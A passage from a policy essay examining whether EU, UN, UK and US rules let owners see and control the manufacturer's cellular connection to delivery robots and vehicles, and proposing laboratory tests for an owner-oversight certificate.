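Suppose the manufacturer of the office's delivery robot replaces its Quectel module with one from Telit Cinterion. This reduces the worry that Beijing could give orders to the module maker. But the manufacturer still holds the SIM contract, and the office's firewall still can't record the robot's cellular traffic. Telit may also have its own link to the robot for firmware updates, as Quectel might have had.

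As Madeline Carr told MPs, cars from every country send data to their manufacturers, and no rule on country of origin would have stopped General Motors from selling its drivers' data. A ban can remove one party that might misuse a connection, but it doesn't let the owner see any more of the connection.

Origin can also be hard to define. In December 2024 Quectel licensed its designs and manufacturing technology to Eagle Electronics, a start-up that makes modules in Ohio. WireScreen reports that another American company, Finite State, is to compile and audit the firmware. Parton told the committee that it remained to be seen whether Eagle was a trusted supplier, and that the case raised the question of how anyone would certify one. A buyer might have better grounds to trust this module than an unaudited one designed in California, but that would be because of the audit, and a module made in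 Shanghai could be audited too.

Tor Indstøy told the same committee that countries could use components from all over the world if they controlled the connections properly. He wants risk-based rules, and complained that regulators still treat connected vehicles as mechanical devices instead of data centres. WireScreen lists several technical protections against a misused module, including signed firmware and update servers run by the equipment manufacturer. These would shift some of the module maker's power to the equipment manufacturer rather than to the owner.

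### Vehicle rules that apply to every manufacturer

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicles in the European Union and several other markets. It has applied to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type and describe its external interfaces to the approval authority, but owners have no right to that description.

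The manufacturer must also watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road, partly by analysing vehicle data and logs. It must respect drivers' privacy when it does this. But the regulation gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep collecting data over the modem and doesn't require them to show the owner what they collect.

Its companion, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. Before an over-the-air update runs, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what it is for, what it will change and how long it will take. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether it worked. A bus company could use these notices to keep a record of updates, but this duty to inform doesn't give the user a veto. The regulation also doesn't cover a diagnostic command that stops a bus without changing any software, the possibility that the British workshop rule left open.

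### European rules for robots and other products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that connect to a device or network, including delivery robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Three of them would help an owner directly:

- Where automatic security updates are on by default, the user must be able to turn them off or postpone them.
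- The product must record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data or functions.
- It may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose.

The office could use the first to test an update on one robot. The second might reveal that somebody had changed the robot's settings remotely, though the act doesn't require a log of every outside connection. The third is limited because the manufacturer describes the intended purpose. If that purpose includes "improving our models", a lot of camera footage may count as necessary.

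The act also requires manufacturers to keep technical documents, including a list of software components and photographs of the product's internal layout. Market authorities can demand these documents, but the office can't, even though one of the photographs might show the modem.

European radio law comes closest to requiring disclosure of every radio. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, the instructions for a product that transmits must state its frequency bands and maximum power. A manual that lists 832 to 862 megahertz, for example, suggests a 4G modem. If the manual lists only Wi-Fi and Bluetooth frequencies but a scan finds the product on a mobile network, the manufacturer has probably broken the law. This check is easy, but few buyers are likely to know about it. It doesn't reveal who holds the SIM contract, and a manufacturer trying to hide a radio would leave it out of the manual.

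Since August 2025, the directive has also required many internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data. The supporting technical standards require the user documentation to list network interfaces exposed in the factory settings. They deal mainly with how an attacker might get in, so they don't require a list of the servers the product contacts.

The Data Act, another EU law, gives owners some of what the security laws omit, though security is not its main purpose. It covers cars as well as robots. Before a sale, the seller must tell the buyer what type of data a connected product generates, roughly how much, and whether it can store the data on a remote server. For products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, users must be able to get that data easily, and directly from the product where this is relevant and technically feasible. An owner could therefore see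 a robot's battery readings, but the law doesn't provide a record of when the robot sent them or to which address.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. Much of it concerns origin, although an MP at the British hearing said the European approach names no countries. The proposal would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in critical sectors, and would speed up the development of European cybersecurity certificates. A future certificate could include owner oversight, but the proposal does not require it.

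### Labels and minimum standards in Britain and the United States

Britain's product security law has applied to connected consumer products since April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide updates. An office robot could meet all three requirements and still contain an undisclosed modem.

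The British rules draw on a longer European standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645. Under provisions of the standard that Britain did not make compulsory, consumers should be told what telemetry a device collects, who uses it and why, and devices should keep working locally when they lose their network connection. Legislators who want to protect owner oversight could start with these provisions.

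The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary FCC label for wireless consumer products, with a code that buyers can scan for details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates. It excludes cars and products on the Covered List. The programme has started slowly, and UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025. The label's criteria cover passwords, data protection and updates, but not whether the owner can monitor or close the manufacturer's connection.

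The table compares what these rules require. "Owner" includes an operator that leases the machine.

| Rule | Disclosure of every radio | List of destinations | Working disconnect | Traffic records for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US origin rules: Covered List, connected vehicles, Pentagon purchases | No; the FCC has proposed parts lists | No | No | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Interfaces described to the authority only | No | No | No |
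| UN Regulation 156 | No | No | No | No, only notices about updates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Internal photographs, for authorities only | No | No, but users can postpone security updates | Partly: a log of internal activity |
| EU Radio Equipment Directive | Largely: frequency bands in the manual | No | No | No |
| EU Data Act | No | No | No | The product's data, but not its connections |
| Proposed EU Cybersecurity Act revision | No | No | No | No |
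| UK product security law | No | No | No | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | No | No | No |

Neither of the two middle columns contains a clear yes. A manufacturer could follow every rule that applies to its robots and still sell one that sends encrypted data to unnamed servers and stops working when somebody removes the SIM.

### What a certificate for owner oversight would have to test

No existing scheme appears to certify owner oversight. The tests proposed here are inferred from the cases and designs in earlier sections, and no standards body has endorsed them as a set.

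The European approval test for eCall's dormant modem shows that a laboratory can check a modem's behavior as well as its security. The same kind of test would work for a robot whose manufacturer says its modem is off.

The manufacturer would start by making claims specific enough for a laboratory to disprove.

| The manufacturer declares | The laboratory | The robot fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Every radio, SIM and eSIM subscription, and who controls each | Buys several robots anonymously, opens one and reads the eSIM's settings | The laboratory finds one that is missing from the declaration |
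| Every destination, with its purpose and expected daily volume | Records all traffic for a month, during normal work, faults and an update | Data goes elsewhere or exceeds the stated volume |
| How to disconnect, and what then stops working | Disconnects the robot, listens for transmissions and keeps it working for a month | It tries to connect, or loses a function the manufacturer said would remain |
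| Where the owner can get a log of connections | Compares that log with its own recording | A connection is missing from the log |
| Which updates and commands need the owner's approval | Sends real ones from the manufacturer's servers without approval | The robot acts on them |

In the second test, the office's delivery robot would send about 8,640 status reports in 30 days, one every five minutes. The owner's log should contain an entry for each report, plus one for any 40-megabyte upload. The laboratory can compare the log with the robot's traffic without decrypting anything. It could also ask the manufacturer for test keys and check that the reports contain only what the declaration says.

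In the third test, the laboratory should also try to make the robot reconnect. It could block the Wi-Fi to see whether the robot switches to its modem, reset the robot to factory settings, and install an update. When the laboratory reconnects the robot, it should check whether a month of stored reports goes out at once.

Certification would also let laboratories test cars despite the locked eSIMs that stopped outside researchers from testing most makes. A manufacturer that wants the certificate has a reason to supply a test subscription for the laboratory's private base station and to help the laboratory send real commands.

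### A machine that recognises the test

That cooperation creates a different problem, because software might recognise the test network and behave better than usual. For example, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could detect a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it.

The laboratory could guard against this by buying a second robot anonymously and running it in an ordinary building with its original SIM. To get the certificate, the manufacturer would have to authorise the mobile operator to send that SIM's usage records directly to the laboratory. If the robot in the shielded room used 1.3 megabytes a day and the one in the ordinary building used 27, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference.

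Rare behaviour is harder to catch in testing. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance each day of making an undeclared upload. A 30-day test of one robot has about a 55% chance of missing this behaviour (0.98³⁰). Testing five robots reduces that to about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰) if their uploads are independent. The extra robots don't help if they all upload on the same date, or only near a particular building. The certificate should state how long the laboratory tested and how many robots it used, so that buyers don't take it as proof that the robot can't do anything the test didn't detect.

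A review of documents, like EY's of Yutong, would be much cheaper, but it can't replace these tests.

### How an update could void the certificate

The laboratory tests one combination of hardware and software, but the manufacturer may change the software the following week. An update could add a destination, make the robot stop working offline, or change which subscription the eSIM falls back to. The module's firmware could also change, perhaps through the module maker's own servers, so the certificate has to cover it separately.

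Repeating every test after every update would be safest but probably unworkable. If the tests take a month and the manufacturer issues updates monthly, the certificate would always describe the previous version. Owners would have to choose between a certified robot and one with the latest security fixes. Repeated testing would also be expensive. If the full set of tests cost £200,000 (an invented figure), one round would cost about £36 for each of the 5,632 humanoids Unitree sold in three years, and twelve rounds would cost about £430 each.

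It would be better to certify designs that ordinary updates can't change, such as a physical switch for the modem and a separate gateway that the manufacturer can't update without the owner's approval. After an update, the laboratory would need to repeat only the tests that depend on the main software, chiefly the test of whether the robot keeps working offline.

UN Regulation 156 offers a model for deciding when to repeat the tests. A manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved, and a software identification number links the vehicle's approved systems to their software. An oversight certificate could use a similar number that the owner can read on the robot. If an update altered the radios, destinations, disconnect, log or approval settings, the number would have to change and the old certificate would stop applying. The manufacturer would be the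 first to judge whether an update had altered any of these, so the laboratory would need to buy updated robots from time to time and check.

If an update causes a certificate to lapse, owners need to know before they install it. They should also be able to stay on the certified version for a reasonable period and still receive urgent security fixes. The manufacturer would then have to maintain two versions for a while, which is expensive, and smaller companies might refuse.

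Requiring the owner's approval for updates and commands would also reduce the danger that most worries supporters of bans, which is that a government could order a manufacturer to disable its robots abroad. Such an order would probably reach the robots as an update or a command. If a robot had to wait for staff approval, the office might learn of trouble elsewhere before approving it. Staff could still approve a harmful update that looks routine.

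No test of the robot can cover a model on a remote server, because the manufacturer can replace the model without changing the robot's software or identification number. The certificate could at least list which functions depend on such a model and confirm that the robot can work without those functions.
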